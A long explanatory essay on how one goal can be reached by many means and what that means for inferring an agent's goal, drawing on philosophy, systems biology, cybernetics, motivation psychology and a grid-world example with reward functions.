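# How one goal can be reached by many means, and what that implies for identifying an agent's objective

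## Ends, means and why one goal allows many courses of action

An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a frog or a computer program. A goal, also called an end or objective, is whatever the agent's behaviour aims to do or bring about, and a means is a course of action by which the agent pursues it. Most goals can be pursued by more than one means. Someone who wants to get to work, for example, can walk or take the bus. The same action can also serve different goals, since a passenger on that bus may be going to work, going to the dentist or keeping out of the rain. Observing behaviour is therefore an unreliable way to identify an agent's goal, and knowing the goal is only limited help in predicting what the agent will do.

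William James gave the classic illustration early in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings sprinkled near a magnet fly to it. If a card covers the poles, the filings press against the card for ever, although a short detour round the edge would bring them to the magnet. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly when nothing is in his way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it ends at the magnet depends on chance. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". He made the same comparison using an upturned jar of water, in which air bubbles lodge beneath the glass, while a frog swims back down and finds its way round the rim.

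James used the contrast as a test for the presence of a mind, but only a narrower point matters here. A description of Romeo's path would leave out the most important thing about him, which is that he has a goal he might pursue differently tomorrow, for example by bringing a ladder.

A goal is multiply realisable when different courses of action can achieve it. How much the means can vary depends on the kind of goal. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another. Romeo wants to be on top of the wall only because Juliet is behind it, so this goal is instrumental and a gate would serve him just as well. The distinction between outcome goals and history goals matters more for what follows. An outcome goal concerns only the state the agent reaches, while a history goal also concerns how the agent got there. A climber could use a helicopter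 to achieve the outcome goal of being on the summit, but not the history goal of climbing the north face. History goals reduce the available means, sometimes to a single one, and some philosophers hold that means are often part of the end.

### Equifinality

Systems theorists call the same phenomenon equifinality, a word that comes from embryology. The German biologist Hans Driesch, in *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908), applied it to *Tubularia*, a small stalked relative of the jellyfish that can regrow a lost head. The stem first lays down two rings of tentacle rudiments. Driesch cut off the outer ring as soon as it appeared, and the animals still ended up with complete heads. Individuals from the same colony did this in different ways, which Driesch summarized as "one starting-point, one end, but three different means and ways". Some finished the remaining ring, pushed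 the incomplete head out of the stem's horny sheath and then budded the missing part. Some broke down everything they had built and began again. In others the remaining ring became two, which were badly placed at first, and later growth corrected the proportions.

He did not think the choice between the three was random. He argued that identical conditions could not produce different results, so some difference in age or metabolism had to be responsible. The American biologist T. H. Morgan had found such a difference in the flatworm *Planaria*. Small pieces of the worm regrow their missing parts when fed, but rearrange their existing material when they fast. Starting points described as the same may therefore differ in ways no one has yet observed.

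In *General System Theory*, the Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1968) widened the term to include cases where the starting points also differ. His standard example is the sea urchin, which can develop into a normal animal from a whole egg, half of a divided egg, or two fused eggs. He also showed that this needs no mysterious explanation. If a substance flows into an open system (one that exchanges matter with its surroundings) at a constant rate E and breaks down at a rate k times its concentration, the concentration settles at E/k whatever its starting value. A closed system cannot behave like this in all its parts, because it conserves some total, such as its mass, so a different starting total leads to a different end state.

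That derivation was meant to counter vitalism, the doctrine that natural science cannot explain life. Von Bertalanffy wrote that equifinality led Driesch to embrace vitalism. Driesch's own text is more careful, because he said he would not argue "in this easy way" from equifinality alone and incorporated the phenomenon into his other arguments for vitalism.

The chemical example shows that equifinality is broader than having a goal. A tank of reacting liquid that always settles at E/k is equifinal, but few people would say it has a goal. In *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, an abridged chapter of a 1945 book, the marine biologist E. S. Russell (2018) wrote that one mark of goal-directed activity is that "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it". For example, a newt that loses the lens of its eye grows a new one from the edge of the iris, a tissue that plays no part in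 forming the lens of an embryo. Russell conceded that lifeless systems can also reach one equilibrium from several starting points, but he held that living things differ in their persistence and their use of alternative means.

Von Bertalanffy thought equifinality separated organisms from physical devices, but Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality* notes that computer models of goal-oriented behaviour have since blurred the distinction. More recent work treats equifinality as one of several ingredients of goal-directedness. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* also requires that the direction come, or at least appear to come, from the system itself, which excludes a leaf blown about by the wind.

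### A different thesis with the same name

Philosophers of mind use "multiple realisability" in a different sense, to mean that a single kind of mental state can have many different physical bases (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Multiple Realizability*). Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that pain cannot be identical with any one kind of brain state, because mammals, birds and octopuses all seem able to feel it even though their nervous systems differ greatly. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as economics, whose categories he thought would never match those of physics one for one.

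That thesis relates a mental state to the physical state that underlies it at the same moment, whereas a means normally comes before the end and helps to cause it. Romeo's climb, for example, is over by the time he reaches Juliet. The two claims also rest on different evidence. Thomas Polger's 2024 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes growing doubt about how common multiple realisation in the brain is. In one much-cited case, experimenters redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex. The animals could see, but sceptics point out that they saw poorly and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the features of normal visual cortex. The claim about goals doesn't depend on the outcome of that debate, because someone who believes that every mental state has exactly one physical basis can still agree that Romeo might have used a ladder.

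### Six routes across a grid

A toy case lets us count the means to one goal. An agent starts in the south-west corner of a 3-by-3 grid and travels to the north-east corner one square at a time. The shortest trip takes four moves, two east (E) and two north (N), which can be ordered in six ways: EENN, ENEN, ENNE, NEEN, NENE and NNEE. The first and last keep to the edge, while the other four pass through the centre.

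Three technical terms describe the set-up. The environment consists of the situations the agent can be in, the actions open to it and what each action leads to. In notation, T(s, a) = s′ says that action a in state s leads to state s′; here the states are the nine squares and the actions are moves to a neighbouring square. (Where chance plays a part, T gives probabilities instead.)

A policy is a rule, π(s) = a, that gives the agent's action a in each situation s. Even on this grid, policies outnumber routes. On four of the squares, east and north both lead toward the goal, and every other square short of the goal has only one sensible move, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 policies take a shortest path from wherever the agent is. From the starting corner, they produce only six different routes, because policies that differ only on squares the agent never enters produce the same route.

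A reward function expresses a goal in numbers by giving a value to each state or action: R(s, a) = r. Suppose each move loses 1 point and reaching the far corner earns 10. Each of the six shortest routes then totals 6 points, and the next shortest, which take six moves, total 4. Shorter routes therefore score higher than longer ones, but the six shortest all score the same.

Suppose an observer sees the agent take the route ENEN once. At least three goals fit this observation. The agent may have wanted to reach the corner, to reach it by way of the centre, or to follow exactly this route. The first is an outcome goal and the other two are history goals. The table gives the short routes that satisfy each goal.

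| Route | Reach the corner | Reach it by way of the centre | Follow ENEN exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EENN | yes | no | no |
| ENEN | yes | yes | yes |
| ENNE | yes | yes | no |
| NEEN | yes | yes | no |
| NENE | yes | yes | no |
| NNEE | yes | no | no |

The relation between goals and behaviour is many-to-many. Each column of the grid shows one goal that permits several behaviours, except the last, where the goal is so specific that only one will do. The row for ENEN shows one behaviour that fits several goals. Motivation psychologists have terms for both directions. Etkin (2023), in *Variety among Means*, calls the means to one goal its "equifinality set" and says that most goals have several. *Counterfinality* (Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues, 2018) calls a means "multifinal" if it serves more than one goal at once, as a mouthwash does when it both prevents cavities and whitens teeth.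 A "unifinal" means serves only one goal. Multifinality in this sense describes what the mouthwash does. The observer of the grid has a further difficulty, because the agent's trip would have served all three goals but the agent may have had only one of them.

The trip is also consistent with far more than three goals. If any non-empty list of acceptable short routes counts as a possible goal, the six routes make 63 goals, and 32 of them include ENEN. Most of the 32 would be odd things to want (ENEN or NNEE, but none of the others), but the trip does not rule them out. It also does not rule out other types of goals. The agent may have been trying to get as far as possible from where it started, which on this grid leads to the same corner. Or reaching the corner may be only an instrumental goal, because there is a charging point there.

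The number of ways to reach a goal depends on both the goal and the environment. In a corridor one square wide, there is only one shortest route to the far end. On a 10-by-10 grid, there are 48,620 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite corner. If the route doesn't have to be the shortest, the number is unlimited even on nine squares, because the agent can step back and forth any number of times before it arrives.

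The count also depends on how finely the observer describes what the agent does. An observer who sees only the start and the finish cannot tell the six routes apart, while one with a camera over the centre square can separate the four that cross it from the two that do not. *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* starts from a standard puzzle about a person in the street who raises a hand, either to hail a taxi or to swat a wasp. If the two movements were identical, watching the arm could not separate the intentions. But the paper cites behavioural experiments in which slight variations in a movement carried information about what the person intended. Closer observation therefore removes the ambiguity that comes from coarse description. In the grid, some ambiguity remains even when the observer sees every move, because an agent that wants only the corner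 and an agent that wants to go through the centre can make exactly the same four moves.

### Two problems

An observer who wants to infer a goal from actions has to read along the rows of the table. People do this constantly, usually without noticing. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, model this inference as planning in reverse, where the observer considers which goals would have led a roughly rational agent to act as this one did. All three goals fit the trip by ENEN, so the observer needs something more to decide between them, such as having some idea of which goals are common or seeing another trip.

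A designer who tells an agent only where to end up leaves the route open, and some routes may do damage. Suppose there is wet paint on the centre square and the designer asks only that the agent reach the corner. Four of the six short routes cross the centre, so an agent that picks one of the six at random will ruin the paint two times in three while still doing what the designer asked. The designer could instead set a history goal, "reach the corner without crossing the centre", but would have to think of the paint beforehand.

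That goal also has to be written into a reward function with care. EENN avoids the centre and ENEN crosses it, but both enter the corner by the same move from the same square. A reward given only on arrival, and based only on the current square and move, must therefore be the same for both trips. To reward only one of them on arrival, the designer has to enlarge the state so that it records whether the agent has already crossed the centre. Likewise, when an AI system learns from a reward function, its score gives it no reason to avoid whatever the designer left out of the function.

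## The view that ends are bound up with their means

Some scholars dispute the idea that a goal is fixed and the routes to it are interchangeable. In *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation*, Schwartz and Wrzesniewski (2019) criticize social scientists for long having sharply separated means from ends and treated the relation between them as "essentially arbitrary". They cite forty years of research suggesting that people pursue some activities as ends in themselves. Philosophers have raised related objections since Aristotle.

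The idea that ends are "bound up with" their means covers at least four claims, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest. The causal claim is that the means a person uses shape the result they get. The constitutive claim is that some means are parts of the end, as playing well is part of a good performance. The specification claim is that vague ends, such as a good holiday, have no means until deliberation makes them definite. The rule-bound claim is that some ends, such as winning a game, can be reached only by permitted means.

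### How means shape results

The causal claim was central to a quarrel about revolution. In June 1938 Leon Trotsky, the exiled Bolshevik leader, published the essay *Their Morals and Ours* in the magazine *The New International*. The American philosopher John Dewey, who had headed the commission that cleared Trotsky of the charges in Stalin's Moscow Trials, criticised it in the same magazine that August. According to Novack's *Liberal Morality* (1965), Trotsky wanted to reply but other work got in the way.

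Trotsky wrote that only an end can justify a means, that the end needs justifying too, and that a means is permissible if it "really leads to the liberation of mankind". Dewey (1938), in *On Their Morals and Ours*, agreed with much of this, since he also thought that only consequences could justify means. His objection relied on a distinction between two senses of "end". One is the end-in-view, the idea of a result that a person has while acting, such as a builder's idea of the house. The other is the consequences that the action produces. Dewey counted the builder's idea as itself a means, because it directs the work.

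The consequences of an action depend on the means used, whatever the end-in-view. A government that stages false trials in the hope of a free society produces, at least for now, a society with false trials. Dewey thought the maxim "the end justifies the means" had earned its bad reputation because people treated the end-in-view as sufficient justification and stopped checking what their means would bring about. He accused Trotsky of a version of this mistake. Trotsky had named liberation as the end, but he deduced the means, class struggle, from a supposed law of history and never compared it with alternatives. Dewey likened him to a physician who deduces the only way to health from one favoured law of biology and then stops studying the body.

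Dewey's essay suggests that an end can have more than one possible means, though it could easily be cited for the view that each end has its own proper means. He asked for a "free and unprejudiced search for the means", which makes sense only if there may be more than one candidate. He did not rule out class struggle, but he added that there are probably several ways of conducting it and that people could choose among them only by looking at their consequences.

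Novack, writing as a Marxist, replied that the laws of class struggle are generalisations from a long historical record, and that people often know in advance which means will fail. A lathe operator does not need an experiment to find out that a wooden peg won't cut steel, and Novack thought workers do not need one to find out how an employer will respond to a request for higher wages. He is right that experience narrows the search, though Dewey had already allowed for historical evidence in his essay. But such experience mostly rules out means, and more than one may remain, just as the operator who has rejected the peg may still have several bits that are hard enough.

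The causal claim is true, but its bearing on multiple realisability depends on what "end" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes someone who ought to take a job in Alaska and could either fly there or travel free on a merchant ship. The flight costs more than the job pays. If the end is being in Alaska, there are two means to it, one of them a bad bargain. If the end is everything that follows from the trip, the two journeys have different ends, as would any two courses of action. On that reading the causal claim contradicts multiple realisability, but only because it counts every consequence of an action as part of the end, and nobody sets out to bring about every consequence, most of which they could not foresee.

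Means can also affect which ends are worth having. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a reformer who has reason to improve a college's policy but can do so only by killing an old don who vetoes every change. The natural conclusion is that the reform is not worth it. The killing would still be a separate event from the reform, and the difficulty would disappear if the don retired.

### Means that are parts of the end

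Aristotle wrote of things that are "toward the end", a phrase often translated as "means". Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two relations that the Greek phrase covers. The first is causal. The end is settled beforehand and the means helps to produce it, as a cloak helps to keep someone warm or a drug helps to relieve pain. The second relation holds when something "counts in itself as the partial or total realization of the end". Wiggins calls such a thing a constituent of the end.

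Playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata, not a cause of it in the way that flicking a switch causes a room to light up. A month of practice is a causal means to a good performance, and a more gifted pianist might need only a week. But no pianist could replace the slow movement with something else and still have played that sonata.

A means can be a constituent of an end without being required for it. Soup may be part of a good dinner, in the sense Wiggins describes, but a salad could have taken its place. The written notes of a sonata, by contrast, are both part of the sonata and required for it.

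Even a required part usually allows some variation in how a person supplies it. The pianist has to play the slow movement but can choose the fingering, the instrument and, within limits, the tempo. The constitutive claim therefore removes only the candidates that lack a required part. It is right, however, that swapping parts changes the character of the whole, while swapping causes need not change the result. A person warmed by a cloak may be just as warm as one warmed by a fire, but two good dinners with different courses are different dinners, and a host who particularly wanted one would not be content with the other.

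### Ends too vague to have means

On this view, deliberation about a vague end starts with deciding what the end is, and the search for means comes afterwards. A person who wants a good holiday might consider a week of hill walking or a week in the museums of Lisbon. Until they decide what would make a holiday good, neither week is a means to a definite end, so they can't start looking for trains and hotels. Wanting to be warm, by contrast, is definite enough for a person to start looking for a cloak.

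The title of Aurel Kolnai's 1962 paper, *Deliberation Is of Ends*, seems to contradict Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means. Wiggins thinks Aristotle was closer to Kolnai than the remark suggests. On his reading, Aristotle regarded finding and specifying the end as partly an intellectual problem, and assigned it to practical wisdom. Wiggins uses the same idea to explain why Aristotle said that choices show a person's character better than actions do. A self-indulgent man's individual actions might look like anyone else's, but his choices reveal what he mistakenly takes the good life to be.

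In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) treats specification as a relation between two ends or norms, distinct from both applying a rule and finding a means. He thinks specification is possible because the ends people start with are not "absolute" in logical form, meaning that they need not apply strictly to every possible act. For example, "Have a good holiday" does not cover most of what a person might do in August.

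Richardson also states the main objection to his own view. An opponent might grant that people change and refine their ends while thinking, but say that nothing makes one refinement more rational than another, so this is "deliberation about ends" in name only. Wallace and Kiesewetter's *Practical Reason* (2024) lists whether reason can criticise ends, or only the choice of means to them, among the standing questions of the whole subject. Richardson had sketched an answer in his Harvard dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986). A person should specify an end so that it fits best with all their other ends. Suppose the holidaymaker also wants to spend little, sleep late and see a sister who lives by the sea. A cheap room near the sister then fits better than a dawn trek across a glacier, so preferring it is not arbitrary. Fit may still leave ties, however, as it would if the holidaymaker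 had a second sister in another town.

Specifying an end differs from finding a constituent of it, though a critic could question this because the week by the sea looks like a constituent of the good holiday. A constituent belongs to an end that the person already understands, whereas specification changes what they are aiming at, and so what counts as success. Once the holiday is for seeing the sister, a week of rain is no great failure, though it would have ruined a holiday for swimming.

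If we accept the specification claim, a vague wish for a holiday could turn into any of several definite holidays, each with its own means, such as a train or a car. There is as much variety as before, but some of it lies between ends and only the rest between means. While the holidaymaker is still leafing through brochures, more evidence would not help an observer decide whether the goal is Lisbon or the hills, because that question does not yet have a true answer.

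### Goals that rule out the easiest means

In *The Grasshopper* (1978) the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game in a way that builds a restriction on means into the goal. Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, divide his definition into three elements:

- The prelusory goal is one that makes sense apart from the game, such as a ball being in a hole or a person standing on a mountain top.
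- The constitutive rules forbid the most efficient means to it. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole, and a mountaineer may not take a helicopter.
- The lusory attitude is the player's acceptance of these rules because they make the game possible.

A farmer who harvests by hand because a machine costs too much also uses an inefficient means, but he isn't playing, since he would buy the machine if he could afford it. A professional golfer who cares only about money is still playing, because he accepts the rules to make a game of golf possible, even though he wants the game only for the pay.

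Winning, which Suits calls the lusory goal, means achieving the prelusory goal in the way the rules specify. By definition, then, a cheat who drops the ball in the hole by hand achieves golf's prelusory goal but does not win. In rock, paper, scissors, anyone could beat an opponent's throw by waiting to see it, so the game is a contest only because the rules forbid waiting.

The rule-bound claim is therefore correct about winning. But the rules forbid only some means, and Hurka and Tasioulas describe success in a game as achieving its goal as efficiently as the rules allow. For a mountaineer, this includes choosing the best way up.

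In *Games and the art of agency*, Nguyen extends Suits's analysis by distinguishing achievement play from striving play. In achievement play, people play in order to win, or for what winning brings, such as money. In striving play, they take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle, which reverses the usual order of means and ends. Marathon runners, for example, generally adopt the finish line as a goal because of what they have to do to reach it. If they cared about being at the finish line for its own sake, they would take a taxi.

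His evidence that striving play exists comes from choices players make outside the game. He and his wife are evenly matched at racquetball, and he tries hard to win when they play. Yet he thinks it would be reasonable to turn down free lessons that only he would receive, because they would spoil the match. Someone who wanted to win as often as possible should take them. He also describes "stupid games" such as Twister, which are funniest when the players fall over, but only if they were trying not to.

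A sceptic could say that these players simply want fun, and that trying to win is an ordinary means to it. Nguyen can accept much of that, but he thinks that during play the player has to take on winning as something like a final end. In *Games and The Fluidity of Layered Agency*, which comments on Nguyen's later book on games, Ferrero (2021) explains why this is difficult. If players keep in mind that winning matters only for the sake of striving, winning may stop motivating them, so they have to put their real purpose out of mind for a while. The racquetball and Twister cases make it plausible that people can do this, but they are examples to reflect on, and Nguyen did not test them on players.

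Nguyen does not think Suits's definition covers every game, because some role-playing games, such as *Fiasco*, seem to involve no obstacles. The rule-bound claim applies only to play that consists in overcoming obstacles, and to activities outside games, such as hiking, that people take up in the same spirit.

Ferrero also describes how means can become fixed even when the end permits others. A woman stranded on a salt flat can see her team a few miles off. She walks straight towards them and changes course whenever they move, so her means depend entirely on her one end. If a mountain hides the team, she can no longer steer by them. She has to adopt getting round the mountain as a temporary end, and once she has picked a trail, she saves effort by not reconsidering it at every step. Her final end hasn't changed, and another trail would serve it equally well. She sticks to this one because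 her sight and planning time are limited, so her persistence is poor evidence that she cares about the trail.

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, distinguishes an act, such as making a false promise, from an action, which is an act done for the sake of an end, such as making a false promise in order to get some cash. On her view, a person chooses the whole action, which counts against the idea that people first pick an end and then treat the means as a technical detail. Someone who walks to work for the exercise and someone who walks to save the fare perform the same act but different actions. A borrower who lies to get cash and one who pawns a watch to get it also perform different actions, and only the first does wrong. Their shared end shows that Korsgaard's view still allows people to pursue one end through different acts.

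### When means and ends fuse in experience

Psychologists have studied a different kind of closeness between means and ends, based on how an activity feels to the person doing it. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, define intrinsic motivation as the degree of perceived fusion between an activity and its goal. They propose that fusion grows when the activity and goal often occur together, when the connection between them is unique, when they resemble each other, and when the goal follows quickly. The person then sees the activity as more useful, engages in it more, and comes to feel about it as they do about the goal. Fishbach and Woolley, in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, give the example of a stroll in the park. People asked why they are strolling have little to say except that they want a stroll. The same walk can be a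 means separate from its goal when it is part of a commute.

Uniqueness is the condition that bears most directly on multiple realisability. A writer who can express herself only by writing should feel more strongly that writing and self-expression are one than a writer who also paints. *Diluting Identity*, a dissertation that Kruglanski supervised, applies this idea to social groups, treating them as means to their members' goals. In its first two studies, people identified less with a group when other groups serving the same goal came readily to mind. *All Roads Lead to Rome* argues that having several means motivates people more at the start, when they are unsure of reaching the goal, while a single means motivates them more near the end, when they want a simple plan. All of this research assumes that goals often have several means and studies how the number affects people.

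Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, put a number on fusion. They used mutual information, a measure of how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If M is whether a step succeeds and E is whether the reward comes, then

I(M; E) = H(E) − H(E|M),

where H(E) is the uncertainty about the reward beforehand and H(E|M) is the uncertainty left, on average, once the result of the step is known. Suppose a player's attempts succeed half the time, and a success always brings the reward while a failure never does. Beforehand the reward is a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and afterwards there is none, so I(M; E) is 1 bit. If success brings the reward only 90% of the time and failure brings it 10% of the time, the figure falls to about 0.53 bits.

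They predicted that people become more absorbed as this quantity rises, even when they earn no more. In the main task, participants saw a tile on a screen and had to press the spacebar before it vanished. Some tiles stayed for 750 milliseconds, which made success easy, and others for 250, which made it almost impossible. This let the experimenters control the success rate while players felt they had been just in time or slightly slow. The experimenters also set the chance that a success would bring a 10-cent jackpot. Each person played two versions of 50 trials.

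Reported absorption rose with mutual information over its whole range in both the first experiment (365 participants) and the second (249 participants). Across the different settings of the game, the correlation between the two was 0.88. The theory also predicts, less obviously, that a player who earns less can be more absorbed. When a success always pays, a player who succeeds half the time earns 5 cents a trial at 1 bit of mutual information, and should be more absorbed than one who succeeds 80% of the time and earns 8 cents a trial at 0.72 bits.

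These results suggest that people get absorbed when the outcome depends heavily on what they do next. They don't show whether absorbed people would refuse another way of getting the reward, because pressing the spacebar was the only option in the game.

A second set of studies looked at persistence. Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025), in *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, recruited 2,000 American adults who had made New Year's resolutions and surveyed them up to four times in a year. On a seven-point scale, people rated their resolutions higher for usefulness and importance (6.27) than for enjoyment and engagement (5.41). But enjoyment ratings predicted how well people said they had kept their resolutions at the next survey (standardised effects of 0.22, 0.10 and 0.08 at the three follow-ups), while importance ratings did not. Only 577 people completed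 all four surveys. A one-month study in China, with 267 people at the end, found the same pattern.

The researchers then studied behaviour. Among 439 people who wanted to walk more, those one standard deviation above average in enjoyment took about 1,250 more steps a day. Participants reported the past two weeks' steps and rated their enjoyment in one sitting, so the study does not show whether enjoyment increased walking or the reverse. The last study randomly assigned people to be introduced to a product-scanning health app as either a fun game or a source of useful information. Among the 763 people analysed, the game group scanned an average of 11.6 products in a day and the information group 9.2. The difference is reliable but small compared with the variation between people.

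Fishbach and Woolley's review describes a gym experiment that manipulated how people chose their means. Gym-goers who picked the weight-lifting exercise they most enjoyed did about 50% more repetitions than those who picked the one they thought most effective, although the exercises were similarly difficult. The means that seems most effective may therefore not be the one that achieves a person's end, a point Dewey would have recognised.

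None of these studies measured whether people regarded the means as replaceable. They used enjoyment as the sign of fusion, but people can enjoy one means to an end while knowing that others exist. A runner who has come to love running can still get healthy by swimming. But she may now have two goals, health and running, and swimming serves only the first.

### Writing the means into the end

Defenders of multiple realisability can reply to all these cases by including whatever a person values about the means in the description of the end. The marathon runner's end is to cover the course on foot. A chess player who dislikes winning by ugly but effective moves aims to win elegantly. Once the end is fully described, there will usually still be several means of achieving it.

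The reply works, but it turns apparent outcome goals into history goals. The runner and the taxi passenger finish in the same place, so their goals can differ only in how they got there. The reply also makes the number of means depend on how much the description of the goal includes, just as the number of short routes across the grid fell from six to four to one. If the description can include anything, every course of action can have its own end, and a goal that includes every action fits any behaviour. A reasonable limit is to include a feature only if the agent would count the attempt as a failure without it. For example, a commuter's goal of getting to work would not include the colour of the bus.

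Dewey's point about consequences creates a further difficulty, because people can include in an end only what they have thought of, as with the wet paint on the grid. The reply therefore works much better for describing a goal in hindsight than for stating one in advance.

In striving play, a person tries to win for the sake of the struggle. If we include the struggle in Nguyen's end at racquetball, that end becomes "a hard-fought game". He cannot pursue it by aiming at it on each shot, because he has to aim at winning the point. A full description of him therefore needs both ends, and he could reach either one by other means. Tennis might have given him as good a game, and a drop shot might win the point as well as a smash.

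Even under the strict rules of chess, there are many ways to win. The quickest checkmate comes on Black's second move. White has to advance the pawn in front of the king's bishop by one or two squares and the pawn in front of the king's knight by two, in either order. Black moves the king's pawn one or two squares and then gives mate with the queen. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different games. Even with White's moves fixed, Black has two ways to win, and longer games allow vastly more. An end leaves no choice of means only if it specifies a single course of action in full, and few ends do, since even a ceremony with a fixed text leaves the speaker free to pause.

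Philosophers of practical reason generally allow this freedom to choose among means. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a person with good reason to do something has reason to follow "any one (but only one)" of the plans that would help. Someone who intends to go to Alaska but refuses to fly is consistent if they believe there is another way to get there.

The constitutive and rule-bound claims narrow multiple realisability without contradicting it, by excluding means that lack a required part or break a rule. The causal claim contradicts it only if an agent's end includes every consequence of the action. Under the specification claim, a vague end has no means yet, so this claim conflicts with multiple realisability only until the person has decided what they want. All four claims make it risky to count the means to a goal from a short description of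 the result.

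## What an agent does when its path is blocked or its goal is met for it

The agent's trip across the grid was consistent with at least three goals. An observer will learn more by interfering than by only watching. She could close the centre square and see whether the agent goes round it, or carry the agent to the far corner and see whether it stays there. An agent that wanted only to be in the corner would go round the closed square, and would stay in the corner if carried there. An agent that wanted to reach the corner by way of the centre would have a reason to go back after being carried there.

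Philosophers have used responses like these to define having a goal, but the definitions keep running into counterexamples. The responses have worked better as tests of which goal an agent has.

### Flexible pursuit as the mark of a goal

The best-known modern attempt to define purposeful behaviour grew out of weapons research, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a short philosophical paper that followed from that work, defines behaviour as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose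 in this sense, but a clock does not, because its movement is orderly but has no final condition, and neither does a gun, because its owner can just as well fire it at random.

The torpedo works by negative feedback, so the gap between where it is and where it should be controls what it does next. If it points ten degrees left of the ship, it turns right, and it turns less as the gap closes. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that all purposeful behaviour needs a signal from the goal at some time, but not always during the movement. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too quickly for the sight of the frog to correct the strike. They also noticed that feedback can increase the error it should correct. A patient with damage to the cerebellum who lifts a glass of water overshoots, overcorrects and overshoots again by more, until the water spills.

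The philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), counted circumstances instead of describing machinery. Take a system in a starting state e, and consider every set of surrounding conditions f that it might meet. If c(e, f) is the course of events that follows, then

V = { f : c(e, f) ends in the goal }

is the set of conditions under which the system gets there. Braithwaite called V the variancy, and he called behaviour plastic when V has more than one member. Suppose one agent on the grid plans its route and another always moves ENEN, whatever is in the way. With the centre square open, both reach the corner. With it closed, only the planner does, so the planner's variancy contains both conditions and the other agent's contains one.

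Ernest Nagel added a second requirement, persistence. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths, and as persistent if it makes compensating changes when something within a certain range would otherwise knock it off course. Nagel's favourite example was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays at about 90%. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

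### A marble in a bowl

A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it rolls back if flicked. It seems to be both plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel admitted that the same would be true of almost any process that restores an equilibrium, so he and others looked for a further condition that would count kidneys as goal-directed but not the marble. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers six candidates and rejects them all.

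| Proposed extra condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies |
| Those restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles drop out, because each responds separately to the blood |
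| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most real goal-directed systems drop out, because they work by matching one to the other |
| The two are independent except for the balance that the system itself creates | The marble qualifies, because the balance disappears if someone shatters the bowl |
| The causal link between the two is complex and indirect | Anyone can complicate a pendulum, for instance by making its temperature depend on traffic over the Golden Gate Bridge |

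Bedau concludes that the marble's return to the bottom serves no goal because no one and nothing benefits from it, not because the marble lacks complexity. If an animal's organ of balance consisted of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, the object would move exactly as the marble does, but its movement would contribute to a goal, because balance is good for the animal.

Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, replies that a man might set out to count the blades of grass in his garden for no reason. He has a goal, though reaching it is good for nobody. Bedau allows in a note that it may be enough for someone to believe the result is valuable, but the man need not believe even that. Value may still distinguish organs from marbles, but people's goals don't seem to depend on it.

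Kodaj prefers to defend Braithwaite and Nagel directly. He denies that the marble is persistent, because it will get stuck if someone fixes barriers to the inside of the bowl. A rat that finds a passage blocked in a maze looks for another. This is the difference James saw between the iron filings and Romeo, and it is real. But the same argument would rule out a torpedo that simply steers towards the sound of a ship, since it will run aground on a sandbank between them, and the torpedo was supposed to be the clear case. Whether a system is persistent depends on which disturbances we have in mind. The marble copes with flicks, the torpedo with a ship that changes course, and the rat with walls. It is more natural to say that persistence comes in degrees, and that the marble has very little of it.

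### Missing goals and single means

Another difficulty is that an agent may never reach its goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, mentions a salmon swimming toward the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. The salmon has no final condition to reach, and no signal from the goal can correct its course. Tugby discusses a similar case from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. The cat could crouch the same way while waiting for a bird, which leaves open what makes the mouse its goal.

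We can often identify an agent's goal by asking what it would do if the thing it wanted appeared, but this test can fail in both directions. If a cat is crouching in wait for a mouse, we expect it to chase and catch a mouse that comes out. But the cat's owner might put down some salmon at that moment, and the cat might lose interest in the mouse even though it had been waiting for one. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it was not crouching there for cream. Adding "provided nothing gets in the way" does not fix the test, because nobody can list everything that might get in the way. And if an obstacle is defined as whatever stops the cat from succeeding, the statement becomes true of any goal at all.

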